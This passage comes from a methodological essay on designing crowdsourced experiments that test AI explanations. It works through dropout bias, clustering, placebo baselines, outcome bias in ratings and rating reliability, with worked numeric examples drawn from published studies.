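The same thing could happen with explanations. In the age-guessing experiment, random heatmaps scored only 0.66 points lower than real ones. No worker saw both kinds, so those who saw random heatmaps had nothing better to compare them with. Perhaps workers barely noticed the difference in quality, or perhaps each group used its own standard. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which. In principle, if standards differ between groups, a worse explanation could even get a higher score than a better one.

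Behavioural measures avoid the problem when their units mean the same thing to every worker. A guess of 34 years, an estimate of $800,000 or a switch from "no" to "yes" doesn't depend on what the worker considers large or helpful. Reference points can still influence behaviour, for example when workers move their estimates towards a number on the screen, but the groups then differ in what they do, not just in how they use a scale. Every group must also do the same tasks, because following the AI on 80% of easy cases is not equivalent to following it on 80% of hard ones.

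Workers' answers are behaviour, but their confidence in those answers is a rating, which can depend on the standard they apply. The same is true of the trust ratings that Yin and colleagues collected, since a worker who has read that a model is 95% accurate may hold it to a higher standard. In that experiment, however, trust ratings moved in the same direction as how often workers switched to the model's prediction, so different standards probably don't explain the result. Researchers can also show every group the same good and bad examples before asking for ratings. This gives workers a common reference point but reveals part of what the experiment is comparing.

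### Workers who leave and workers who return

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but comparing their results is valid only if they stay comparable. In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) found that participants in online experiments often quit before the end, and that more quit in some conditions than in others. They showed how misleading this can be by reporting absurd findings from their own experiments, including one in which imagining putting on eyeliner appeared to make people lose weight. Presumably more men than women dropped out of the eyeliner group, which lowered its average weight.

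Another of their false findings, a believable one, was that people who had to explain their views on gun rights ended up less favourable to guns, on average, than people who did not. According to Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less, and Other Strange (and Untrue) Conclusions*, 36% of the group that had to explain its views dropped out, while nobody left the control group, which had nothing to write. Most of those who quit opposed gun control, so their leaving lowered the group's average support for guns.

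Explanations can easily have the same effect, since they give workers more to read for the same pay. Suppose 100 workers do a task with explanations and 100 do it without. In each group, 50 are careful and get 80% of the answers right, and 50 are in a hurry and get 60% right. Explanations don't change anyone's accuracy, so both groups should average 70%. But 30 of the hurried workers find the explanations tedious and quit. The remaining 50 careful and 20 hurried workers in that group average 74.3%, so explanations seem to have raised accuracy by more than four points.

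Dropout can bias the comparison even when both groups lose the same share of workers. If 20 hurried workers quit the group with explanations and 20 careful workers quit the group without them, each group loses a fifth of its members. The averages, however, become 72.5% and 67.5%, so the apparent benefit of explanations is now five points. Similar final group sizes are even weaker evidence against bias, because a requester can keep recruiting until every group is full.

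Researchers need to record every worker from the moment of assignment and report how many left each condition, along with what they know about those who left. They can also put long instructions and consent forms before the assignment, so that impatient workers leave before joining a group. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout with two simple instructions, one of which stressed the importance of not quitting midway.

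Workers who come back are no longer new to the study, and an analysis that counts two visits as two people overstates the sample size. A worker might even open the HIT, dislike the condition, leave, and return in the hope of an easier one, which lets workers partly choose their own condition instead of being randomly assigned.

The larger experiments guarded against repeat participation. Yin and colleagues allowed each worker to take part only once and barred earlier participants from later experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also excluded anyone who had taken part in their previous experiments. Leong and colleagues checked for repeated internet addresses and removed four of 400 participants from one experiment as a result. This check is easy but imperfect, because two people in one household may share an address and one person with two accounts may use two. The software also has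 to store the condition of anyone who leaves partway, so that a returning worker gets the same one.

### Counting workers rather than answers

One worker who plays 21 games provides less information about the effect of explanations than 21 workers who play one game each, because results from the same worker tend to be alike. Someone who is good at the game, for example, wins most of the time. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between workers. The ICC is 0 if one worker's results are no more alike than results from different workers, and 1 if each worker's results are all the same.

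With m answers per worker, the design effect shows how much clustering inflates the variance of a group's average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. In the image-guessing game, 69 workers played 1,469 games, so m is about 21. With an assumed ICC of 0.05, which would be modest for a game of skill, the design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.05, or 2. The effective sample size is then about 735 games, and the margin of error for a comparison between groups grows by about 40%. If the ICC were 1, the effective sample size would be 69, the number of workers. The formula doesn't apply to comparisons of a worker's own sessions, where lasting differences between workers largely cancel out.

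Simple analysis methods can handle clustering. Yin and colleagues calculated one switching rate per worker and compared those rates, so each worker counted once. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which estimates each worker's tendency to guess high or low. Their main tests had 994 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available. That equals the 998 workers in the four groups with a model, minus one for each group, and is far below the nearly 10,000 estimates those workers made. In the radiology experiment, each worker judged only one sentence, so m was 1 and clustering by worker could not arise.

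Chu and colleagues also used a mixed-effects model for their results, but they had planned the size of their experiment as if all guesses were independent. They calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group to detect a difference of one year. They collected an average of 827.5, which they said gave them a 93% chance of detecting it. Those guesses came from about 83 workers per group, at ten guesses each. The chance of detecting a one-year difference falls quickly as the ICC rises:

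| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Effective guesses per group | Chance of detecting a one-year difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 828 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 571 | 82% |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 436 | 71% |
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 296 | 54% |

The extra guesses make up for clustering only if the ICC is below about 0.06. Above that, the effective sample falls short of the experiment's target of 546 guesses per group. Adding workers would have helped more than adding photographs. With an ICC of 0.1, doubling the number of photographs per worker from ten to twenty raises the effective sample from 436 to 571 guesses per group, while doubling the number of workers raises it to 871. In any case, the real heatmap improved on the AI's guess alone by only 0.4 years, less than half the difference the experiment was designed to detect.

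## Experiments in which the same workers supply the baseline

A worker's own performance without explanations can serve as the baseline, which removes most of the noise from lasting differences between workers. This is only one of several possible baselines, and each answers a different question:

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The person alone | The combined effect of the AI's output and its explanation |
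| The AI's output without an explanation | The effect of adding an explanation |
| The AI's output with an empty or random explanation | The effect of the explanation's content |
| The same worker before seeing explanations | The worker's change once explanations appear, including any effect of practice |

Suppose workers decide correctly 55% of the time alone, 65% with the AI's output, 68% with the output and an empty explanation, and 70% with the output and a real explanation. A paper could truthfully report a gain of 15, 5 or 2 percentage points, depending on which of the first three conditions it uses as the baseline.

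Most studies use a condition without explanations as the baseline, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). That suits a developer deciding whether to add explanations to a product, but the developer may also want to know whether something simpler would work as well. In the hotel-review study, Lai and Tan told one group that the AI was about 87% accurate. These workers were right 74.6% of the time, slightly more often than those who saw a heatmap instead (72.5%). Workers also followed the AI more often when told, falsely, that its accuracy was about 50% (chance level) than when told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant "5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect.

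### Placebo explanations

An explanation can also change behaviour merely by being there. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. The reason "because I have to make copies" added no information, but 93% still agreed.

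Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether empty reasons work for software too. Their participants were 30 people with a background in IT who came to a laboratory in Munich, not crowd workers, although other papers often cite the experiment alongside crowd studies. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each of three groups. Participants used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group got no explanations. Another got placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read that the app used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs, and also saw how certain its recommendations were.

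Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten in the group with real explanations. The gap between two and nine is unlikely to be due to chance, but groups of ten are far too small to show that placebo and real explanations work equally well.

For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. With ten people per group, zero against four has a p-value of about 0.09. The placebo explanation promised "the best result" to anyone who followed the recommendation, and some participants in that group gave the better result as their reason for choosing salad. This promise, rather than the mere presence of an explanation, may have persuaded them.

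Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers use placebo explanations as a baseline, because without one they cannot credit an effect to an explanation's content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used one on Mechanical Turk in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Three groups totalling 108 workers practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended a move after each mistake. The placebo was a sentence such as "This move is the most advantageous", while a real explanation might be "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Workers then solved up to five test puzzles without help.

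The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the assistant. On the test, which rewarded speed and few moves, workers who had read real explanations averaged 0.129, compared with 0.102 for the placebo group (p = 0.024) and 0.110 for the group without explanations. Only the difference from the placebo group was significant. These scores exclude 163 of the 371 test attempts because workers didn't finish the puzzle, spent over five minutes on it or got it wrong more than ten times. Explanations could have affected which attempts were excluded, so the exclusions may have biased the comparison, even though each group lost a similar share.

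Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) followed up in *Beyond Satisfaction* with 189 people from Prolific, another recruitment platform. Participants tried to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. On the test, they missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after none. Again, real explanations were significantly better than placebos but not clearly better than nothing, although participants who received them earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either other group. The researchers also report that the placebo and no-explanation groups performed equivalently, meaning that their average errors differed by less than half a year (p = 0.036). That margin is generous, since it is larger than the 0.35-year difference between real explanations and none.

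In both studies the placebo group did slightly worse than the group without explanations. These differences could be due to chance, but a placebo that does harm makes the real explanation look better than it is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports a clear case of this from a laboratory study with 60 students. Participants watched a simulated AI label 40 photographs as cats or dogs, then predicted whether it would label 50 new ones correctly. Some saw sensible highlights on features such as eyes and ears, some saw highlights mostly on the background, and some saw none. Those who saw background highlights expected significantly more mistakes than either other group, although the AI had been equally accurate for all three. Those who saw sensible highlights didn't expect the AI to be more accurate than those who saw none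 did. If the background highlights had been the only baseline, the sensible ones would have seemed to raise confidence in the AI.

Lai and Tan's random heatmap, by contrast, made workers follow the AI more. A bad explanation can therefore raise or lower the baseline, and researchers need a group without explanations to tell which happened. They also need this group when the placebo is an explanation taken from a different case, as in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which used language models as judges instead of people. A swapped explanation has a realistic length and style, but a person may notice that it doesn't fit the case and trust the AI less.

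### Why a gain needs a control group

A control group that does the same tasks without ever seeing explanations shows how much workers improve through practice alone. Subtracting its gain from the other group's gain is called difference in differences:

effect = (after − before, with explanations) − (after − before, control group)

Suppose workers with explanations improve from 62% to 71%, while the control group improves from 60% to 66%. The workers with explanations gain nine points, but six of them would probably have come with practice, so the estimated effect of the explanations is three points. Comparing only the final scores would give five points, because it ignores the two-point difference at the start.

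The calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally without explanations. Random assignment makes this assumption reasonable on average, though one group may still learn faster by chance. Readers can't do this subtraction for the guessing game because Ray and colleagues left out the control group's win rates.

### How much precision a baseline adds

A baseline sometimes also makes an estimate more precise. Precision depends on the variance of the estimated effect, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new workers. Let s be the standard deviation of workers' scores, n the number of workers in each condition, and r the correlation between the same worker's two scores. r is close to 1 if workers who do well once nearly always do well again.

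| Comparison | Variance of the estimated effect | With s = 1, r = 0.5, n = 50 | Total workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, final scores only | 2s²/n | 0.04 | 100 |
| The same workers in both conditions | 2s²(1 − r)/n | 0.02 | 50 |
| Change scores compared between groups | 4s²(1 − r)/n | 0.04 | 100 |
| Separate groups, with the baseline as a covariate | 2s²(1 − r²)/n | 0.03 | 100 |

With separate groups of n workers, each average has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2s²/n. If the same n workers do both conditions, each worker's difference has a variance of s² + s² − 2rs², or 2s²(1 − r), because whatever the two scores share cancels out. The average difference then has a variance of 2s²(1 − r)/n. With r = 0.5, 25 people who do both conditions give as precise an estimate as 100 people split into two equal groups.

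A change score is a worker's later score minus their earlier one, so comparing average changes between groups is the same as difference in differences. This comparison uses four averages instead of two, so it has twice the variance of the within-worker comparison. When the correlation r between a worker's two scores is 0.5, the extra noise cancels the benefit of the baseline, and the variance is 0.04 with or without it. Below 0.5, change scores are less precise than later scores alone.

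Covariate adjustment makes better use of the same data. The researcher predicts each worker's later score from the earlier one, then compares how far each group's scores differ from the predictions. Subtracting the whole earlier score assumes that a worker who starts ten points above average will stay ten points above it. With r = 0.5, the best prediction is five points, because part of the early lead was luck. In the example above, this method removes only one point of the two-point head start and estimates the effect at four points. The estimate's variance is 0.03, a quarter less than without a baseline. In large randomised experiments, covariate adjustment is at least as precise as comparing either change scores or final scores alone.

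Short sessions tend to produce low correlations because a few tasks measure skill poorly. If the intraclass correlation in the guessing game were 0.05, as assumed earlier, the correlation between two sessions of five games would be only about 0.21. Compared with using final win rates alone, comparing changes would then raise the variance of the estimated difference between groups by 58%, while covariate adjustment would lower it by 4%. More games per session would make the baseline more useful.

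### Practice, fatigue and carry-over

The formula for workers who do both conditions leaves out bias from practice, fatigue and carry-over from one condition to the next. Researchers usually address practice and fatigue by counterbalancing, so that half the workers start with explanations and half start without. Three conditions have six possible orders, and researchers can use all six or choose three so that each condition comes first, second and third equally often.

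Suppose explanations raise accuracy by five points and practice adds four points in the second half. Workers who start without explanations will appear to gain nine points from them, while those who start with explanations will appear to gain one. Averaging the two gains gives the true effect of five points.

Counterbalancing doesn't remove carry-over that differs between the conditions. Workers may learn from explanations which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong, and they can still use that knowledge after the explanations disappear. If this adds three points to their scores in a later half without explanations, workers who start with explanations will do two points worse with them than without. The average estimate falls to 3.5 points, which understates the benefit of explanations because some of it carries over into the half without them. Researchers can check for this by comparing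 only the first halves, but that turns the experiment into one with separate groups and loses the extra precision.

Instructions can limit some kinds of carry-over. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), participants saw four images with explanations and decided after each one whether to recommend the model. The researchers told them that each image came from a different model, so that one bad explanation would not affect trust in the next model. The instruction can't stop participants from getting better at reading explanations. Nourani and colleagues used separate groups partly to avoid such learning effects.

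### Alternating blocks with a control group

Alipour and colleagues combined several of these baselines in their study of an AI that answers questions about images. Their paper doesn't name a recruitment platform, so it shouldn't count as a Mechanical Turk study. They divided 90 participants into six groups of 15, who completed 10,513 trials in total. One group never saw explanations. The other five alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks of five without. Four of these groups each saw one kind of explanation or a small combination, and the fifth saw every kind.

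After predicting whether the AI would be correct, participants saw the right answer and the AI's five most likely answers, so even the control group could learn where the AI was weak. Comparing blocks with and without explanations shows how well the same people predict the AI's correctness in each condition. The control group shows how much they would have improved without explanations. If the explanation groups do better than the control group in blocks without explanations, they have probably learned something lasting about the AI.

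Alipour and colleagues report that all the groups with explanations were more accurate overall than the control group (p = 0.0001). The difference was significant on trials in which the AI was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not on trials in which it was right (p = 0.061). Explanations may have helped people spot errors. They may instead have made people more suspicious in general, which would also raise accuracy on the trials in which the AI was wrong, since someone who always predicts a mistake will catch every mistake. If the AI was wrong more often than right, suspicion alone would raise overall accuracy too.

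The researchers limited each session to an hour to prevent fatigue and asked participants to do as many trials as they could. The control group completed 4,124 trials, or 275 per person, while the group with every kind of explanation completed 846, or 56 per person. If everyone used the full hour, the control group spent about 13 seconds on each trial and the other group more than a minute, partly because its members also rated the explanations. The control group had far more practice, which should have helped it, but it may also have rushed more. A placebo group with something equally long to read and rate would have helped separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of slowing down.

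The p-values are also too low, because the chi-squared test that Alipour and colleagues used doesn't account for clustering. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.01 would give the control group a design effect of about 3.7.

### Two studies from 2026

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) used workers' own first judgments as the baseline. The 21 Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of short answers that an AI system had written from documents it found. One answer in each pair was better by design, because it drew on more relevant passages or covered more of the topic. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and judged again. Judgments favouring the better answer rose from 84 to 165 out of 300.

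Every worker judged first without explanations, and no group judged twice without them. Some workers might have changed their minds on a second look, or because they took being asked again as a hint that they should. The rise of 27 percentage points is probably too large for these effects to explain fully, but only a control group could show how much of it would have happened without the explanations.

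The explanations also nearly revealed which answer was better. For some of the worse answers, workers read that the response "has no traceable origin", while the better one came with a list of sources. The study therefore shows that workers respond to a plain warning about quality, but not that they can judge quality from an explanation of how the system reached its answer. Randomly attaching the warning to one answer in each pair would show how far workers follow it regardless of the text.

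Six workers each completed the maximum of five HITs and together supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the sample is effectively smaller than 300 independent judgments. Comparing workers with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences in their preferences, but not the effect of differences in how strongly they react to explanations.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, recruited 34 people with programming experience through Prolific. Each reviewed nine proposed code changes, three under each of three conditions, and decided whether to accept them. The AI gave either a bare recommendation, a recommendation with comments, or a recommendation with comments and detailed explanations attached to the relevant lines. The pilot study had only the two conditions with comments. The researchers later added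 the bare recommendation as a control, which let them test whether either amount of explanation was better than none.

| Condition | Average trust rating, out of 5 | Decisions that matched the AI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.67% |
| With comments | 3.77 | 89.22% |
| With comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.45% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, full explanations were the only condition that raised trust significantly above the control, and comments alone were the only condition that raised agreement significantly. The researchers had chosen the sample size by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the same person's scores in different conditions. Their trust results imply a correlation of about 0.5 between full explanations and the control, but only about 0.2 between comments and the control. At 0.2, the variance of the comparison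 is about 60% higher than planned, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of comments on trust.

Gao and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions, which guards against practice and fatigue effects. But people who have just read detailed explanations may judge a bare recommendation more harshly than people who have never seen an explanation, which would widen the gap in trust. Analysing only each person's first condition would avoid this, but would leave about 11 people per condition. A programming error also made some sets of code changes appear more often under some conditions than others, so part of the difference between conditions may come from the code.

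The AI's recommendation always matched what the project had decided about the code, so participants who agreed with the AI more often were right more often by that standard. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether explanations help reviewers reject bad advice.

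## When the rating is asked for

Ray and colleagues asked players during each game how helpful the explanations were. Alipour and colleagues asked before participants predicted whether the AI would be right. Yin and colleagues asked about trust in an exit survey, after workers had seen the model's score. Workers know different things at each point, so the same question about the same explanation can get different answers.

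| When the worker rates | What the worker knows | What a high rating can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | What the explanation looks like | It seems clear or convincing |
| After deciding, before the result | Their own decision and how sure they feel | It seemed to help, or the decision felt easy |
| After the result | Whether they were right | It helped, or things went well |
| After a block of tasks | Several results, if the study gives feedback | The explanations helped on balance, or the latest ones did |
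| Once, at the end | The whole task, as far as they remember it | A general liking for the system or the study |

The best time to ask for a rating depends on its purpose. Developers can use ratings given before the decision to learn which explanations people find clear enough to use. They can't use them to detect explanations that misled people, because workers don't yet know the right answer when they give the rating.

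### Ratings after the result

People tend to judge a decision more favourably when it turns out well, even if the result was luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students judged both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller.

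*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case on Mechanical Turk with 692 workers, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Part of this difference may come from a comprehension check just before the rating, which made workers state whether the operation had succeeded.

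Telling workers to ignore the outcome may not help much. Most workers in this replication thought the outcome should count when judging the decision. The 44 who thought it shouldn't still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Asking workers to explain their ratings wouldn't reliably expose the bias either, since only about one in six mentioned the outcome.

The same bias can make useless explanations look effective. Suppose workers play 1,000 games with explanations that have no effect on who wins, and they win 650. They rate the explanation after each result. Winners call it helpful 70% of the time and losers 50% of the time:

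| Worker's rating | Games won | Games lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 455 | 175 | 72% |
| Not helpful | 195 | 175 | 53% |
| All games | 650 | 350 | 65% |

Workers won 72% of the games with "helpful" explanations and 53% of the others. The gap arises entirely because winning made workers more generous.

However, the result can reasonably influence the rating to some extent. Baron and Hershey point out that drawing cards from a deck teaches a person something about the deck only if they don't already know its contents. A worker who has just seen a new kind of heatmap is like someone drawing from an unknown deck. If the heatmap made a wrong answer look right, the worker can discover this only from the result, and ought to lower the rating. Baron and Hershey could isolate the bias because they told students all the relevant probabilities. Researchers can't give workers the equivalent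 probabilities for a heatmap, since nobody knows in advance how likely it is to help a particular worker. A rating given after the result therefore reflects both better information and outcome bias.

### Ratings before the result

If workers give the rating before they learn the result, as in the guessing game, the result of that task can't influence the rating. But confidence and easy items can still raise both the rating and the score. In the earlier made-up example of clear and murky games, this alone produced a gap of 30 percentage points, even though every rating came before the result.

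Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing different workers' ratings of the same item, which holds its difficulty constant. They can also ask workers how confident they are before showing the explanation, then compare workers who started out equally confident. Neither method fully controls for differences in skill.

The results of earlier tasks can also affect a rating. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants got advice from an AI on a series of tasks, and some learned the true outcome after each one. In an exploratory analysis, those participants relied on the AI more over time, but less just after following its advice had turned out badly. Neither pattern appeared among participants without outcome feedback. A worker who rates the tenth explanation before seeing its result has still seen the previous nine. To keep earlier results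 from affecting the ratings, researchers can withhold all feedback until the end or use only each worker's first rating.

Alipour and colleagues asked for ratings twice in the same trial. Before making their prediction, participants rated how helpful each explanation was. At the end of the trial, after seeing the right answer, they rated how much they had relied on the explanations.

Higher helpfulness ratings went with better predictions when the AI was right but worse ones when it was wrong. The abstract leaves out the second half of this result. It describes the ratings as "strongly correlated with human prediction accuracy" and treats this as a sign that the explanations work. The conclusion gives both halves. The graph's caption reverses the two cases, but the main text and the conclusion agree.

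A correlation across all trials can hide this pattern. Suppose participants who give a low rating predict correctly 60% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. Those who give a high rating predict correctly on 80% of the trials where the AI is right, but on only 40% of those where it is wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the high raters predict correctly on 68% of all trials, so high ratings look like a sign of good explanations. If the AI is right 30% of the time, the same participants, giving the same ratings, predict correctly on only 52%, and high ratings look like a warning.

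When the AI was wrong, high helpfulness ratings went with poor predictions, but participants predicted best if they said they had relied on the explanations either very heavily or not at all. Outcome bias could explain part of this difference, since participants who had just learned that they had caught a mistake may have credited the explanation. But the two questions were also worded differently, and a person can rely heavily on an explanation precisely because it looks wrong.

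### Feedback and first impressions

Outcome feedback also teaches workers about the AI, sometimes much more than explanations do. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 280 Mechanical Turk workers and an AI that answers questions about photographs. Each worker saw 100 photographs with the same question, such as "What room is this?", using the first 50 for training and the last 50 as a test. Some workers predicted whether the AI would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. During training, some workers saw how the AI had done as soon as they responded, along with a running score. Nobody got feedback during the test.

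Workers without feedback correctly predicted whether the AI would succeed or fail 62.66% of the time, and feedback during training raised this by about 13 percentage points. Feedback also raised their accuracy at predicting the AI's exact answer from 21.27% to 51.11%. Workers had learned the AI's habits, such as usually answering "no" when asked whether it was raining.

Explanations made no significant difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried heatmaps and a chart of the AI's confidence in its five most likely answers. They showed explanations with feedback throughout, with feedback during training only, or without feedback during the test only. The 280 workers were spread over two tasks and many conditions, so the study could have missed modest effects. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

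The researchers measured predictions and didn't ask for helpfulness ratings. If they had asked at the end, workers who had seen both feedback and heatmaps would have known they were getting better at the task. Those workers could easily have credited the heatmaps for an improvement that came from the feedback.

The order in which workers see the AI succeed and fail can affect ratings too. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) studied this with 111 people recruited from universities and among insect specialists, not on Mechanical Turk. Participants reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a heatmap and a species label that supposedly came from an AI. Of the 40 labels, 19 were correct. Half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after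 every five pictures and filled in a longer trust questionnaire at the end.

Order had no significant effect on the trust ratings of novices, who often couldn't tell which labels were wrong. Participants with training in entomology gave much higher average ratings if they saw the correct labels first (p < 0.001). Their trust started high and fell as the errors appeared. Among those who saw the errors first, trust started low and rose only slightly.

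But the average of the eight ratings is a poor test of whether first impressions last. Participants with no bias might base each rating on the share of correct labels they have seen so far. If the correct labels come first, this share is 100% at the first three ratings, falls to 47.5% at the last, and averages 80%. If the wrong labels come first, it is 0% at the first four ratings, climbs to the same 47.5%, and averages only 17%. Average trust would then differ greatly between the two orders, even though all participants would end with the same opinion.

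Measurements at the end are a better test, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. The order of the pictures still affected the estimates that participants with training in entomology gave of the AI's overall accuracy (p < 0.001), but its effect on the trust questionnaire narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). If Nourani and colleagues had used only that questionnaire, they would have reported no clear effect of first impressions on trust.

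*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) tracked trust in an AI among 201 Prolific participants who completed three sessions within a week. In each session, participants looked for a house that met a list of requirements and could ask the AI for a suggestion, which came without an explanation. The AI's suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect within a session, which gave eight possible sequences. Participants filled in a 12-item trust scale at the end of each session.

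Among people who got one session of correct advice, average trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last (p = 0.013). The researchers take this as evidence that first impressions matter. But as in the insect study, the average includes ratings given when the groups had seen different things. People whose correct session came last had given two of their three ratings before the AI was ever right. Among people who got two correct sessions, the order made no significant difference, although the groups were small enough that a real difference could have been missed. When the wrong session came first, trust rose after each of the two correct sessions that followed, so a bad start was reversible.

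*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) measured trust repeatedly and compared different explanations. Participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI that had high or low accuracy and gave explanations that were either human-like or not. Stated trust in the high-accuracy AI increased over the cases, while reliance on it stayed about level or rose. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust but increased it when the AI was accurate. A study might have missed that effect if it had used an inaccurate AI, or if workers had rated their trust only before they could judge the AI's accuracy.

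A 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, covers work on the same sentencing task. It describes its experiments as laboratory experiments, so they probably weren't run on Mechanical Turk either. It concludes that trust and reliance develop differently over time and that a single measurement is not enough. In its studies, people who had used an AI for longer became more tolerant of its errors, which was not always justified. A high rating at the end of a study may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the AI.

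### Rating as an intervention

Asking for a rating can change how people use an explanation. A worker in a hurry can ignore a heatmap, but having to rate its helpfulness gives them a reason to look at it first. Nourani and colleagues required participants to say, for every picture, whether the highlighted areas were appropriate and whether the label was correct, partly to focus their attention on the label and the explanation. They also warn that asking people directly about trust may reveal the purpose of the study and so influence their answers.

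If rating explanations makes people pay more attention, a study that collects ratings will overstate how much explanations help in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a rating. Suppose workers are right 65% of the time without explanations, 67% with explanations, and 72% when they also have to rate each one. A study that compares the first and last figures will report a gain of seven percentage points, but users of a product with the same explanations and no rating questions would gain only two. Rating could also reduce performance by interrupting the task or tiring people. And a worker who has just rated an explanation as very helpful may feel bound to follow it.

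In the study by Alipour and colleagues, only the groups with explanations had anything to rate. A better design would run each condition both with and without a rating question. Workers who see no explanation could rate something else, such as how clear the photograph is, so that they also stop and look.

### An experiment that would isolate timing

To measure the effect of timing, researchers would give all workers the same tasks, AI answers and explanations, and randomly assign when they rate the explanations. One group would rate each explanation before deciding, another after deciding but before seeing the result, and another after seeing the result. A fourth group would give a single rating at the end, and a fifth would never give one. Comparing the fifth group's decisions with the other groups' would show whether being asked for a rating changes workers' decisions.

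Outcome bias is easiest to measure on the first task. Workers who rate after deciding have already won or lost, even if they don't know it yet, so researchers can compare winners' and losers' ratings in one group that knows the result and another that doesn't. Suppose 62% of winners and 58% of losers call the explanation helpful before they know the result, a gap of four points. In the group that rates after learning the result, 70% of winners and 50% of losers call it helpful, a gap of 20 points. Knowing the result therefore adds 16 points to the gap, and the other four reflect confidence, easy items or real help. The 16 points would include any reasonable learning from the result as well as bias.

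If the win rate is 65% and each worker gives one rating, researchers would need about 640 workers in each of these two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Such an experiment would be large but feasible, since Yin and colleagues recruited 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers for one of theirs.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment for ratings of explanations. The medical experiments come close, but Aiyer and colleagues note that neither the original nor their replication included people who rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. Studies of AI have mostly varied when the system makes mistakes. For example, in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people saw an AI make errors at the beginning,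 at the end, at random or not at all, and were then asked about trust.

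## How reliable the ratings are

Even a well-timed rating contains some chance. Statisticians treat each rating as a true score plus random error, and define reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of ratings

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability by measuring the same thing more than once. They can ask several questions, ask several people, or ask the same people again later.

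| What the researchers repeat | Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The question, in different words | Cronbach's alpha | k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k items / variance of the total score) |
| The rater | Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance |
| The rater | Intraclass correlation | variance between explanations / total variance |
| The occasion | Test-retest correlation | covariance of the two scores / product of their standard deviations |

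Cronbach's alpha measures agreement among the items (the separate questions or statements) of a questionnaire. It is high if, for example, workers who call an AI dependable also tend to call it reliable. If all items vary equally, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with one another, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

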